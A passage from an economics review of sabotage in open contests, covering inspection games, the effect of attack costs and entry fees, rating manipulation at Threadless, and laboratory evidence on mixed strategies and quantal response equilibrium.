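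Cheaper audits reduce the number of attacks. If an audit costs 2 per cent of the harm instead of 5, attacks fall from 5 to 2 per cent of contests. At the original attack cost, the organiser still audits 90 per cent of the time, so undetected attacks fall from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. This matches the finding that cheaper protection helps the stronger contestant even when raising the cost of attacks doesn't.

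Of the many replies to Tsebelis's argument, the most damaging for policy is probably Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992). It shows that the argument fails if the policy-maker moves first, for example by committing to an audit rate that attackers can see. It also shows that when both sides move at once, the argument holds only if the players choose among separate options, such as auditing or not auditing, and only for sufficiently small changes in payoffs. In the audit example, the argument holds at an attack cost of $9,900, which leaves attacks at 5 per cent and brings audits down to 1 per cent, so nearly all the attacks go undetected. It fails at any cost above $10,000, because there are then no attacks.

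Other critics thought the game was too simple. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco argues that police and offenders meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook argues that two players are too few. In a paper also titled *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that the claim holds in some games but not others, depending on how the players are linked. Tsebelis replied with two more elaborate models, one with more options and one in which each side is unsure about the other. According to *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993), penalties in both models still affected the police and not the crime rate.

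Adding a player can make the effect of penalties even worse. Spengler models corruption as a crime that needs both a client to offer a bribe and an official to accept it, with an inspector as the third player. When all three randomise, a higher penalty for the client makes corruption more likely.

Another objection concerns what the organiser knows. Spengler credits it to his supervisor, the economist John Bone, who asked why an inspector should be worse off for missing a crime that nobody ever discovers. The 5 per cent attack rate in the example assumes that the organiser cares about every missed attack and can estimate how common they are. An organiser who hears only about the attacks it catches may conclude that there are hardly any and stop auditing, in which case every attack would benefit the attacker.

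The players also need to know each other's costs. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, gives an example from American football, in which a captain chooses between passing and running and the opposing team chooses which to prepare for. The captain dislikes passing because the crowd then cheers his receivers instead of him. If the opponents know how strong this dislike is, he passes 4 times in 15 however strong it is, and a stronger dislike only makes them prepare for a pass less often. If they know only that he is equally likely to have no dislike or a strong one, a captain with the strong dislike never passes and one with no dislike passes 8 times in 15, so the average is still 4 in 15.

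The audit example works the same way. Suppose an attack costs half of the potential attackers $1,000 and the other half $4,000, and the organiser can't tell them apart. The second group never attacks and the first attacks 10 per cent of the time, so the overall rate remains 5 per cent. An organiser who surveyed the two groups would correctly find that a higher cost deters each individual, but raising everyone's cost wouldn't necessarily reduce the total number of attacks.

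Rasmusen's example also addresses a common complaint about mixed strategies, that few people toss a coin before committing a crime. Everyone in the example with two groups could have a definite plan, based on circumstances the organiser can't observe, as long as the organiser can't predict who will attack. As in the two-player contest, the perverse effect appears only after the other side, here the organiser, has adjusted to the higher cost.

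### Hidden progress and repeated contests

In the 2014 model, the weaker contestant knows that he is behind and that an attack would put him ahead. A high cost deters attacks in the version by Oishi and colleagues because neither side knows this when deciding whether to attack. They hid the information to simplify the mathematics, since it leaves a finite number of strategies to examine, but their version also describes a contest without a public ranking.

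Suppose both contestants work in the open. If neither attacks, each wins half the time. An attack changes the result only if the attacker is behind by less than *d*. The chance that the two are within *d* of each other is 2*d* − *d*², and the attacker is behind in half of those cases, so an attack raises his chance of winning by *d*(2 − *d*)/2. This gain is the same whether or not his rival attacks, so he has no reason to randomise. He attacks if *q* is below this gain and doesn't if it is above.

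When *d* is 0.4, for example, the dividing line is 0.32. The table compares visible and hidden progress at one cost below that line and one above it, with both contestants working in the open.

| | Visible, *q* = 0.2 | Visible, *q* = 0.4 | Hidden, *q* = 0.2 | Hidden, *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of attacks | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2 | 0 |
| Weaker side wins | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Each contestant's expected payoff | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

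When progress is hidden, raising the cost of sabotage ends the attacks and makes both contestants better off. The weaker contestant doesn't win even when the cost of sabotage is low, because both contestants attack and the damage cancels out.

Naroditskiy and colleagues suggest that their version with uncertain attacks covers contestants who don't know each other's exact productivity, with *s* standing for a contestant's estimate of the chance that an attack will work. This holds only if both contestants still know who is ahead. The perverse effect requires one contestant who can win only by attacking and another who can lose only if she is attacked. If each thinks she may be either one, both face the same decision, and the cost of attacking deters them both.

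An organiser could therefore both hide live rankings and raise the attack cost. Hiding the rankings alone could do harm, since in the example it triples the number of attacks when the cost is low. Hiding them also has a drawback in contests that depend on volunteers, who may want to know which teams are doing well before they join one.

Oishi and colleagues model repeated play in a large population of players who meet in pairs for many rounds, always with hidden progress, and who occasionally make mistakes. Repetition improves payoffs only when *d* is below ½ and *q* is below *d*(2 − *d*)/2, because in all other cases a single round already has a stable outcome that gives each player about half the prize.

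In that region, the only strategy that helps substantially works roughly like the "win-stay, lose-shift" rule from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player repeats a choice that worked and switches after a bad result. With *d* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.2, this raises each player's payoff from 0.3 to about 0.5. The gain comes from both players working in-house, where there is nothing to attack, rather than from working in the open and leaving each other alone. They avoid the cost of attacking, but an organiser who wanted the better work of a crowd gets none of it.

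Repetition can do more when one of the players enforces rules. Sutela and Lindström (2024), in *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits*, construct an infinitely repeated game between drivers and police in which a carrot-and-stick strategy weakens the incentive to speed. That supports Bianco's point about one-off games. The approach would carry over to a contest only if the organiser could recognise returning attackers, because someone who can open a new account for every attack has no record to protect.

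### Wasted effort or a fine

Contestants in the 2014 model don't care whether the cost of an attack is effort or a fine, because both reduce their payoffs equally. The difference is large for society, because effort spent on an attack is lost, while a fine goes to someone else.

Whether a higher cost lowers social welfare depends on whether the cost is effort or a fine. Take again a close contest for $50,000 in which the attack cost rises from $10,000 to $30,000, with one attack on average in either case. If the whole cost is effort, the contest wastes an extra $20,000. If the extra $20,000 is a fine paid to the organiser, the contestants lose just as much, but nothing more is wasted, and the organiser could add the money to the next prize. The higher cost then reduces the contestants' total payoff, but not the combined payoff of the contestants and the organiser.

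A fine doesn't prevent the loss of quality when the weaker side wins more often, but that loss may be small. When *d* is 0.1, the winning solution in a close contest loses about 0.02 of productivity to attacks at the lower cost and about 0.04 at the higher one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the loss of quality matters more than the money depends on what the organiser wants the solution for. If losing the better solution would be a disaster, a fine is no more acceptable than a cost that is simply wasted.

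Paying the fine to the victim, which might seem fairer, makes up for some of her losses but doesn't change the attack rates in the basic model. She receives the money whenever her rival attacks, whether or not she has attacked him, so it gives her no reason to attack more or less.

The result that penalties have no effect on crime depends on the penalty and the inspector's reward being independent, as they are in the standard inspection game. Spengler notes that crime falls if a higher penalty also increases the reward for catching someone, and he considers this a small and reasonable change to the model. A fine that goes to whoever carries out the audits therefore changes behaviour.

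In the audit example, suppose a missed attack does $100,000 of harm, an audit costs $5,000 and an attack costs $1,000. If the organiser can also keep a $25,000 fine from anyone it catches, each audit that catches an attack is worth $125,000 to it instead of $100,000, and the attack rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent. But the fine also makes being caught worse for attackers, so the organiser needs to audit only about 26 per cent of contests, instead of 90, to keep them indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The share of contests with an undetected attack therefore rises about sixfold, from 0.5 to about 3 per cent, although the organiser is $1,000 better off per contest on average.

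## Other models of sabotage, and what open entry changes

In the models so far, an attack either happens or doesn't. Most economists who study sabotage treat it as a matter of degree, like effort. An office worker, for example, can withhold a little information from a colleague or a lot. In their models, raising the cost of sabotage reduces it, as common sense suggests.

### Sabotage as a matter of degree

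This line of research began with workers competing for promotion. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that a firm can gain by narrowing the pay gap between winners and losers, because workers with less to win behave more cooperatively.

Let *W* be the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's, and let *s* now stand for the amount of sabotage a contestant commits, instead of the chance that an attack works. One more unit of sabotage raises his chance of winning by *g*, so it is worth *gW* to him. If *s* units cost him *ks*²/2, the next unit costs *ks*, which rises as he goes on. He stops when the next unit costs as much as it is worth, so *ks* = *gW*, or

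*s* = *gW*/*k*.

Doubling *k* therefore halves sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler's (2015) survey, *Sabotage in Contests*, gives the same condition without assuming a particular cost function: the extra chance of winning from a little more sabotage, multiplied by the prize gap, equals the extra cost.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) analyze a version with three contestants and one winner. A contestant's output is her effort, minus her two rivals' sabotage, plus a random number between −60 and 60. With this range, one more unit of effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120. Effort *e* costs *e*²/70 and sabotage *s* costs *s*²/20. The first column below applies their formulas to a prize gap of 120, and the second keeps that gap but doubles the cost of sabotage.

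| | Sabotage costs *s*²/20 | Sabotage costs *s*²/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by each contestant | 35 | 35 |
| Sabotage by each contestant | 10 | 5 |
| Expected output of each | 15 | 25 |
| Spending on sabotage by each | 5 | 2.5 |

Sabotage falls so much that contestants spend less on it in total, even though each act costs more. The contestants are better off, and so is an organiser who wants output.

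If sabotage cost only *s*²/40, each contestant would commit 20 units of it, and together they would destroy more than they produced. A larger prize gap would then make matters worse, so this is the case where Lazear's advice to narrow the gap is most useful. Amegashie (2013), in another overview called *Sabotage in Contests*, describes his own two-stage model, in which sabotage starts only when the prize passes a certain size. Beyond that size, a larger prize increases sabotage but not productive effort.

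### Why the two kinds of model disagree

A contestant's sabotage depends on his own cost in Lazear's condition, whereas his attack rate in the attack-or-not game depends on his opponent's cost.

The two results differ because a contestant's best choice depends more on what the rival does in the 2014 game. When luck strongly affects the outcome, a little more sabotage improves a contestant's chances by about the same amount whatever his rivals do. He therefore has one best level of sabotage, which falls when his cost of sabotage rises. In the 2014 game, luck has no effect once both sides know their productivities. An attack by the weaker side wins it the whole prize if the stronger side hasn't attacked and nothing if the stronger side has, so each side has to be unpredictable.

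Luck can be added to the earlier example, in which the stronger contestant has a productivity of 0.7, the weaker one has 0.5, and an attack takes 0.4 from its target. After any attacks, chance shifts the gap in productivity by up to 1 in either direction, with every value equally likely. The stronger contestant then wins 60 per cent of the time if nobody attacks, 40 per cent if only the weaker one attacks, 80 per cent if only the stronger one attacks, and 60 per cent if both do. An attack raises either side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, whatever the other does, so it is worth 20 per cent of the prize. Both attack if the cost is below 0.2, and neither does if it is above.

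The attack is still all or nothing here, so luck alone is enough to remove the perverse effect. Hiding the contestants' progress works similarly, as in the version by Oishi and colleagues. But if chance can shift the gap only by less than 0.2, it never changes who wins, and the 2014 result holds in full.

Contests differ in how much luck remains when people decide whether to attack. Little remains if the score is a count of balloons found, but a lot remains if a panel of judges with unpredictable tastes decides the result. The 2014 result is therefore more relevant to contests with a precise public score.

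### Why a crowded contest discourages sabotage

Open entry can bring in hundreds or thousands of contestants. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. A contestant who improves her own work gains on every rival, whereas one who damages a rival's work gains only on that rival, and all the other contestants benefit as much as she does without any effort.

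Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, shows that among *n* equal contestants, a unit of sabotage aimed at one rival raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 1/(*n* − 1) as much as a unit of effort does. In the example above, at the original cost, a contestant who had to target rivals one at a time would commit 10 units of sabotage in total when facing one rival, 5 when facing two, and 1 when facing ten.

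If even the first unit of sabotage has a cost, sabotage can stop altogether when there are enough contestants. At a cost of 0.1 for the first unit, it would stop once there were eleven. A cost too small to matter between two rivals can therefore stop sabotage in a large field.

The number of entrants can be misleading, though. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that if a contestant expects one rival to beat all the others, only that rival is worth sabotaging, and the contest effectively has two contestants. The Shredder Challenge had a huge number of entrants, but the attacker targeted one of the leading teams.

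Konrad's argument also doesn't apply if one act harms every rival at once, as in Harbring and Irlenbusch's model, or if a contestant corrupts the judging in his own favour. Someone who adds fake votes to his own total doesn't share the benefit with anyone.

The number of rivals affects how much contestants gain from sabotage, so an organiser may also want to consider whether to reveal it. *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) shows that contestants can perform better overall when they don't know how many others they face.

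### The best contestants attract the most sabotage

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a target. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, finds that more capable contestants suffer more attacks. Münster reaches a similar conclusion and shows how strong this effect can be.

A contestant must beat every rival to win, and the strongest rival is the most likely to prevent that. Suppose Ann is more likely to win than Bob. Carol, who is sabotaging both, can improve her own chances by shifting some of her sabotage from Bob to Ann. If her cost depends only on the total amount of sabotage, the shift doesn't raise it, so she continues until Ann and Bob are equally likely to win. When everyone does the same, all the contestants have an equal chance, and the contest no longer identifies the best one.

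This holds only if their abilities aren't too far apart, but the gap can be fairly large. In one of Münster's examples, with two able contestants and one weaker one, all three win equally often even if the weaker one's costs are two and a half times as high as the others'.

In Münster's model, making sabotage more costly never helps the weaker side. Suppose Ann competes against Bob and Carol, who both find work twice as costly as she does. Münster's formulas imply that, if luck matters enough for a stable outcome to exist, each wins a third of the time as long as a given amount of sabotage costs no more than one and a half times what the same amount of effort costs Ann. Above that threshold, Bob and Carol no longer sabotage Ann enough to cancel her advantage, and she wins more often. Raising the cost therefore has no effect on who wins at first and then helps the best contestant, which is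 the reverse of the 2014 result.

Before that point, Ann might do better to stay out. She works twice as hard as Bob, at twice the cost, but wins no more often. Münster shows that the ablest people may stay out for this reason, so that one of the least able is certain to win. An entry fee that Bob would accept might be too high for Ann.

An organiser could pay everyone a fixed sum for taking part, but the sum would have to be large enough to attract the most able contestants, so the others would receive more than they needed to enter. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe another remedy, giving a prize to everyone except the person who comes last. Contestants then have the most reason to sabotage the weakest, because they need to beat only one person.

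Münster also considers contestants who are easier to sabotage than others. They suffer more damage and win less often. The San Diego team was a strong rival, and its open board also made it easy to sabotage.

### What an entry fee changes

Many measures that raise the cost of attacks, such as identity checks, also raise the cost of entry. The effect on honest contestants is easiest to see in a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. It works like a raffle, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort.

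Let the prize be *V* and the number of contestants *N*. If the others spend *Y* in total and she spends *x*, her expected payoff is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. She spends until another dollar brings her exactly a dollar, which means *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. When everyone spends the same amount, this gives

*x* = *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

Total spending is *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*, and each contestant expects to have *V*/*N*² left after this spending. People keep entering until that amount just covers the entry fee, *F*, so *N* is about the square root of *V*/*F*. The results for a prize of $10,000 are as follows.

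| Entry fee | Contestants | Effort per contestant | Total effort | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $100 |
| $25 | 20 | $475 | $9,500 | $500 |
| $100 | 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| $2,500 | 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Raising the fee from $1 to $100 drives away nine in ten contestants, but total effort falls only from 99 to 90 per cent of the prize, because those who remain each work much harder. This is reassuring if one person's effort is as good as another's, but somewhat less so if the contestants differ a lot in ability. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows that such differences can reduce total spending in small contests, although this effect disappears in large ones.

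The calculation is more misleading if the organiser needs variety. Suppose the best solution depends on an unusual idea that only one person in fifty would have. With 100 randomly chosen contestants, the chance that at least one of them has it is 87 per cent. With ten, it is 18 per cent. Extra effort by those ten helps only if the idea comes from hard work rather than, say, experience in a different industry. Someone looking for unusual flaws in an AI system faces the same problem.

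A smaller field also makes sabotage more attractive. Suppose a contestant can wreck one rival's entire entry. With 100 contestants, this raises his chance of winning from 1/100 to 1/99, which is worth about $1. With 10, it raises his chance from 1/10 to 1/9, which is worth about $111.

In general, wrecking one rival's entry is worth *V*/(*N*(*N* − 1)) to the attacker, which is always more than the entry fee, though only slightly more in a large field. The fee alone therefore can't deter him, even if he has to pay it again for a new account each time he attacks. If an attack also takes $5 of effort, it costs him $6 in the large contest and $105 in the small one. The attack is about seventeen times as expensive in the small contest, but it is profitable only there.

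A higher attack cost can also backfire in this way, by producing more attacks. The example assumes that people don't foresee the attacks when they decide whether to enter. If they did, even fewer would enter. A $99 fine for sabotage alone would also raise the cost of an attack to $105, but 100 contestants would still enter, and an attack would still be worth only about $1. The size of the attack cost may therefore matter less than whether honest contestants also have to pay it.

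### One person with many names

These calculations assume that each entrant is a different person, but an organiser usually sees only accounts. Suppose the 100 accounts in the large contest belong to ten people with ten accounts each. Each person plans all ten entries together, so total effort is 90 per cent of the prize, as in a contest with ten entrants.

The protection Konrad describes also weakens. Wrecking one rival entry is now worth about $10 to the saboteur instead of $1, because the saboteur's other nine names benefit too. Someone who controls a large share of the entries keeps much of the advantage that would otherwise go to strangers.

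In a raffle where the odds depend on spending, splitting the same amount among several names doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning. It does help in contests where every entry has the same chance. If one person submits ten of 100 equally good entries and everyone else submits one, that person has a 10 per cent chance of winning and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance. When the public votes, someone using several names may also be able to vote several times.

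A fee on each name costs an attacker who needs many names more than it costs an honest contestant, who needs only one. At $1 a name, the fee would hardly reduce honest entry, but it would add $50 to the cost of an attack that needs 50 names. It would do little against someone like the Shredder attacker, who could do his damage from a single account.

### Contestants who rate each other

Some open contests let contestants help choose the winner. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, model a contest in which a contestant can rate a rival unfairly low or herself unfairly high. Each dishonest rating has a cost, which may be only a guilty conscience.

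In their model, skilled contestants gain most from sabotaging other skilled contestants. Less skilled contestants gain somewhat less from sabotaging skilled ones, and sabotaging less skilled contestants is worth least. As the cost of sabotage rises, contestants therefore stop sabotaging less skilled rivals first. Skilled contestants stop sabotaging each other last, and this sabotage is the most likely to change who wins.

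Riedl and colleagues tested the model on ten years of T-shirt design contests at Threadless, an online company whose members rate submissions from zero to five stars. They had 38 million ratings by about 75,000 designers. To separate sabotage from harsh taste, they compared the same people's ratings when they had a design in the contest and when they didn't.

On average, competing designers were slightly less likely to give zero stars than designers with nothing at stake. But when highly skilled designers judged other highly skilled designers, competing raised the chance of a zero by up to 6 percentage points. Designers rated about three-quarters of their own entries, and 97 per cent of those ratings were five stars.

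In 2005, Threadless doubled its prize from $500 to $1,000. Over the next six months, competing raised the chance of giving a zero by 2.2 percentage points more than before, as Lazear's condition would predict. Submissions also improved, so the larger prize encouraged both kinds of effort.

Riedl and colleagues estimate that sabotage changed the top-rated design in 12 per cent of contests and 25 per cent of close ones. Given Konrad's argument, that is a lot for contests that average about 400 entries. But a zero-star rating is anonymous and takes one click, and a leading designer has only a few serious rivals.

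The study provides less support for Münster's prediction that able contestants will stay away. The most skilled designers were more likely to enter the next contest if they had suffered more sabotage, while the least skilled were less likely to. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers enjoy fierce competition. However, the data can't show how many talented people never joined, or what a higher attack cost would do, because Threadless didn't change the cost of giving a dishonest rating.

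### Punishing saboteurs through prizes and ratings

An organiser who catches a saboteur can take away his prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Philip Curry and Steeve Mongrain in which passing a cheater's prize to another contestant reduces cheating. Honest contestants then have some chance of receiving a forfeited prize, and a saboteur risks losing that chance as well as his own prize.

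In the attack-or-not game, giving a confiscated prize to the victim can make attacks more common. Suppose an attack costs 0.2, the stronger side can protect her work for the same amount, and the organiser catches one attack in five. If nobody receives a confiscated prize, the weaker side attacks 20 per cent of the time. If the stronger side receives it, she has less reason to protect her work, and he attacks 25 per cent of the time. She ends up with the prize in 95 per cent of contests under either rule, so the extra attacks cancel out the benefit to her.

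Ratings can make the punishment last longer. In the rating scheme by Lu and colleagues, which labels each contestant good or bad, the organiser's best policy is to pay those labelled bad nothing. This makes the good label valuable but also punishes anyone who loses it by mistake.

If forgiveness is slow, mistakes can leave many contestants with a bad label. Suppose everyone behaves well, but in each contest the organiser wrongly judges 5 per cent of contestants to have misbehaved and always gives them a bad label. If one correctly observed good performance always restores the good label, 5 per cent of contestants have a bad one at any time. If a good performance restores it only one time in five, the share is 21 per cent, and a contestant needs about five contests on average to recover.

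Open entry makes it hard to decide which label to give a new account. If new accounts start with a good label, an attacker can abandon an account with a bad label and register again. If they start with a bad label, honest newcomers have to work without reward until they earn a good one, which keeps some of them out.

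## Laboratory experiments and rule changes in sport

Nobody appears to have tested the 2014 game in a laboratory. Naroditskiy and colleagues asked for such a test, but Oishi and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, who used their model in later papers, contributed only theory. The closest evidence comes from experiments on similar games, in which each side tries to outguess the other, and from sports that changed their rules.

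Experiments on sabotage itself mostly vary the prize. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, list several in which sabotage grew with the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, and one in which people sabotaged each other for status alone. They wrote that the cost of sabotage had not yet received any attention.

### Thieves and inspectors

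In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), the sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the inspection game, in which a higher punishment should reduce inspections and leave crime unchanged. He divided 196 people into potential thieves and inspectors. Rauhut and Junker describe what seem to be the same sessions, held at the University of Leipzig, so the two papers probably count as one test.

The participants first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, a computer then put them into new groups of four, with two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, and one inspector for each thief. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. Inspectors paid 5 points to inspect and received 10 if they found a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and sessions varied in which punishment came first. The stakes were fairly serious,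 since potential thieves started with about €22 on average and lost about €16 of it to theft.

In equilibrium, people steal half the time under either punishment, and inspections fall from 83 to 20 per cent when the punishment rises. The observed ranges below run from the lowest to the highest rate after leaving out the most extreme rounds. The last row is a rough calculation from the midpoints of Rauhut and Junker's ranges.

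| | Equilibrium, low punishment | Equilibrium, high punishment | Observed, low punishment | Observed, high punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential thieves who steal | 50% | 50% | 54–72% | 33–52% |
| Inspectors who inspect | 83% | 20% | 48–64% | 31–56% |
| Thefts that escape inspection, per potential thief | 8% | 40% | about 28% | about 25% |

The higher punishment reduced both thefts and inspections, and Rauhut and Junker's estimates suggest that it affected thefts more. The drop in thefts contradicts the prediction that crime doesn't respond to punishment. But the fall in inspections, which the theory does predict, cancelled most of the benefit. Although the punishment quadrupled, the share of people who stole and got away with it hardly fell.

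Part of the explanation may be that people need time to adjust. Rauhut found that they learned slowly, and they had only 15 rounds at each level of punishment. Rauhut and Junker also simulated the game with computer players that don't know their opponents' payoffs and respond only to their own experience. Over 1,000 rounds without errors, the average rates come close to the equilibrium, so the perverse result can occur without anyone solving the game. When the simulated players make errors, punishment begins to deter theft. The simulation resembles the human results when chance accounts for about half of each decision, although Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of error they assumed.

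Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran the companion experiment with 200 people, this time changing the inspectors' incentives. In equilibrium, stronger incentives to inspect should reduce theft without changing the inspection rate. In the experiment, theft fell, but inspections also rose. This supports the advice to make audits cheaper, because cheaper audits strengthen the incentive to inspect.

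*An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* describes a different experiment, in which people could take money from another participant and the likelihood and severity of punishment varied. People stole more when the deterrent was stronger, except at very high levels. Selfish participants stole less, as intended, but fair-minded ones stole more. Perhaps some people behave decently until they are threatened, in which case heavy policing could also put off honest contestants in an open contest. The 2014 model doesn't account for this, because its contestants care only about the prize and the cost.

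### People respond to their own payoffs

In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, a change in one player's payoffs changes only the other player's behaviour. In experiments, the player whose payoffs changed usually behaves differently too, which economists call the own-payoff effect.

The standard test is a game called matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the other player wins if they differ. If the matcher earns nine times as much for matching on heads as for matching on tails, the matcher still chooses heads half the time in equilibrium, because the opponent chooses heads only 10 per cent of the time. If heads pays four times as much as tails, the opponent chooses heads 20 per cent of the time, and the matcher's rate stays at half.

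*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) collects the results of several such experiments. In one set of sessions, when the valuable side paid matchers nine times as much as the other, they chose it about 64 per cent of the time and their opponents chose it about 23 per cent of the time. When it paid matchers four times as much, the figures were about 55 and 33 per cent. The opponents responded to the matchers' payoffs in the right direction, but less than they should have.

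The effect is much larger when people play only once. In an experiment by Goeree and Holt with 50 people, matching on one side paid four times as much as matching on the other, and 96 per cent of the matchers chose the higher-paying side, compared with an equilibrium rate that was again 50 per cent. Many entrants in an open contest meet a particular rival only once, so their first reactions may be more relevant than behaviour after 50 rounds of practice.

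*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports an exception. Students at Tsinghua University in Beijing played the same game for 50 rounds, and the matchers' average was within three percentage points of the equilibrium. Their opponents avoided the valuable side about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent in equilibrium, although they improved with practice.

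The researchers suggest that people from collectivist cultures may be better at seeing a situation from someone else's point of view, but they say this needs further testing. All their participants said they had heard of game theory, and about a third had taken a course in it. Matchers who had taken one played somewhat closer to the equilibrium, though the evidence for this was weak. Individual matchers also varied a lot around the average, with some strongly favouring one side and others the opposite side. A contestant facing one particular rival therefore can't rely on the average, though it may be all that an organiser facing a large crowd cares about.

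*Bilateral Conflict* (Holt and Palfrey, 2022) reports the experiment closest to a change in the cost of attack. An attacker chose between two kinds of attack, and a defender chose which one to guard against. In one part of the study, 48 University of Virginia students played in fixed pairs for 20 rounds before a change in payoffs and 20 rounds after it. The change gave the attacker 40 cents more for using the first kind of attack, whether or not the defender had guarded against it. For the attacker, this is the same as making that attack 40 cents cheaper.

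The table lists it as a change in cost. The values in the last two rows are the attack rate multiplied by the share of defenders who left that attack unguarded, so they are only approximate for the observed data.

| | First attack expensive | First attack cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who choose it, equilibrium | 33% | 33% |
| Attackers who choose it, observed | 33% | 59% |
| Defenders who leave it unguarded, equilibrium | 56% | 11% |
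| Defenders who leave it unguarded, observed | 41% | 19% |
| Rounds in which it meets no guard, equilibrium | 19% | 4% |
| Rounds in which it meets no guard, observed | 14% | 11% |

Attackers used the attack a little over half as often when it was expensive as when it was cheap, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But defenders were about twice as likely to fail to guard against it when it was expensive, so it got through slightly more often. As in the Leipzig experiment, a higher cost made attacks rarer without making successful attacks much rarer.

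The comparison with an open contest is inexact. Holt and Palfrey's attackers always attacked somewhere, and a higher cost for one attack only made them switch to the other, whereas someone who gives up sabotage in an open contest can do nothing instead. In both experiments, the person responding to the attacker was a defender or inspector, but the stronger player in the 2014 game protects her lead by attacking.

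### What errors do to the 2014 result

In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium to allow for such behaviour. In this model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Each side also takes the other's mistakes into account. As the mistakes disappear, the result approaches the ordinary equilibrium.

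The most common version is called logit. If one of two options is better by *x* on average, a player chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*λx*)),

where *λ*, the precision, measures how sharply people respond to payoffs. At a precision of 0, they toss a coin. In a contest for a prize worth 1, a player with a precision of 5 chooses an option that is better by a tenth of the prize 62 per cent of the time, and one that is better by half of the prize 92 per cent of the time.

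Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) argue in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that a theory with errors could be made to fit anything if the errors could follow any pattern, but that it rules out many outcomes if the errors for each option are independent and come from the same distribution, as researchers normally assume. One value of the precision then also has to fit several versions of a game.

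In the 2014 game, attacking is better than not attacking by *w* − *q* for the stronger side and by 1 − *p* − *q* for the weaker side, where *w* and *p* are again the attack rates of the weaker and stronger sides. Putting these differences into the logit formula gives two equations,

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*λ*(*w* − *q*))) and *w* = 1/(1 + e^(−*λ*(1 − *p* − *q*))),

which have to hold together. The figures below are an original calculation from these equations at a precision of 5, and no experiment has tested them. The precision is a plausible one. Holt and Palfrey's estimate for their own game corresponds to a precision of roughly 3 to 6 if the gap between the attacker's best and worst payoffs counts as the prize.

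| Precision of 5 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker side attacks | 49% | 51% |
| Stronger side attacks | 81% | 39% |
| Expected number of attacks | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Nobody attacks | 10% | 30% |
| Weaker side wins | 9% | 31% |
| Total payoff | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Raising the cost of sabotage now reduces attacks by almost a third, and three times as many contests have no attacks. But the weaker side wins more than three times as often, because nearly all of the reduction comes from the stronger side attacking less.

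The weaker side's attack rate barely changes because two effects almost cancel. The higher cost directly discourages attacks, but it also makes the stronger side less likely to protect itself, which encourages them.

The same calculation at other precisions shows how much depends on the choice of 5.

| Precision | Expected attacks, *q* = 0.2 | Expected attacks, *q* = 0.6 | Weaker side wins, *q* = 0.2 | Weaker side wins, *q* = 0.6 |
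|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 9% | 31% |
| 20 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 4% | 35% |
| No errors | 1 | 1 | 4% | 36% |

If people make any errors, attacks become rarer as their cost rises. The weaker side still wins more often as the cost rises in every row, but the increase is much smaller when people respond only loosely to their payoffs.

The weaker side would win less often only if its attack rate fell enough to offset the higher chance of meeting no response. At a precision of 5, that chance rises from 19 to 61 per cent, so the weaker side would have to cut its attacks by more than two-thirds. Attackers in Holt and Palfrey's experiment cut theirs by a little under half, and the Leipzig thieves by about a third, but costs changed by different amounts in those experiments.

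People who play only once might cut their attacks further. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) fits the logit model to Goeree and Holt's one-shot experiment. The model predicts that 79 per cent of the matchers will choose the valuable side, but 96 per cent did. Adding a second parameter for focal choices removes most of the gap. If a high attack cost attracts as much attention as a high payoff, it could deter a first-time saboteur more than the calculation suggests. It could equally deter the stronger side from protecting herself.

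In repeated matching pennies, by contrast, the logit model exaggerates the own-payoff effect. Goeree and colleagues find that the model fits much better when they assume people dislike risk, and they estimate almost the same degree of risk aversion from three sets of experiments.

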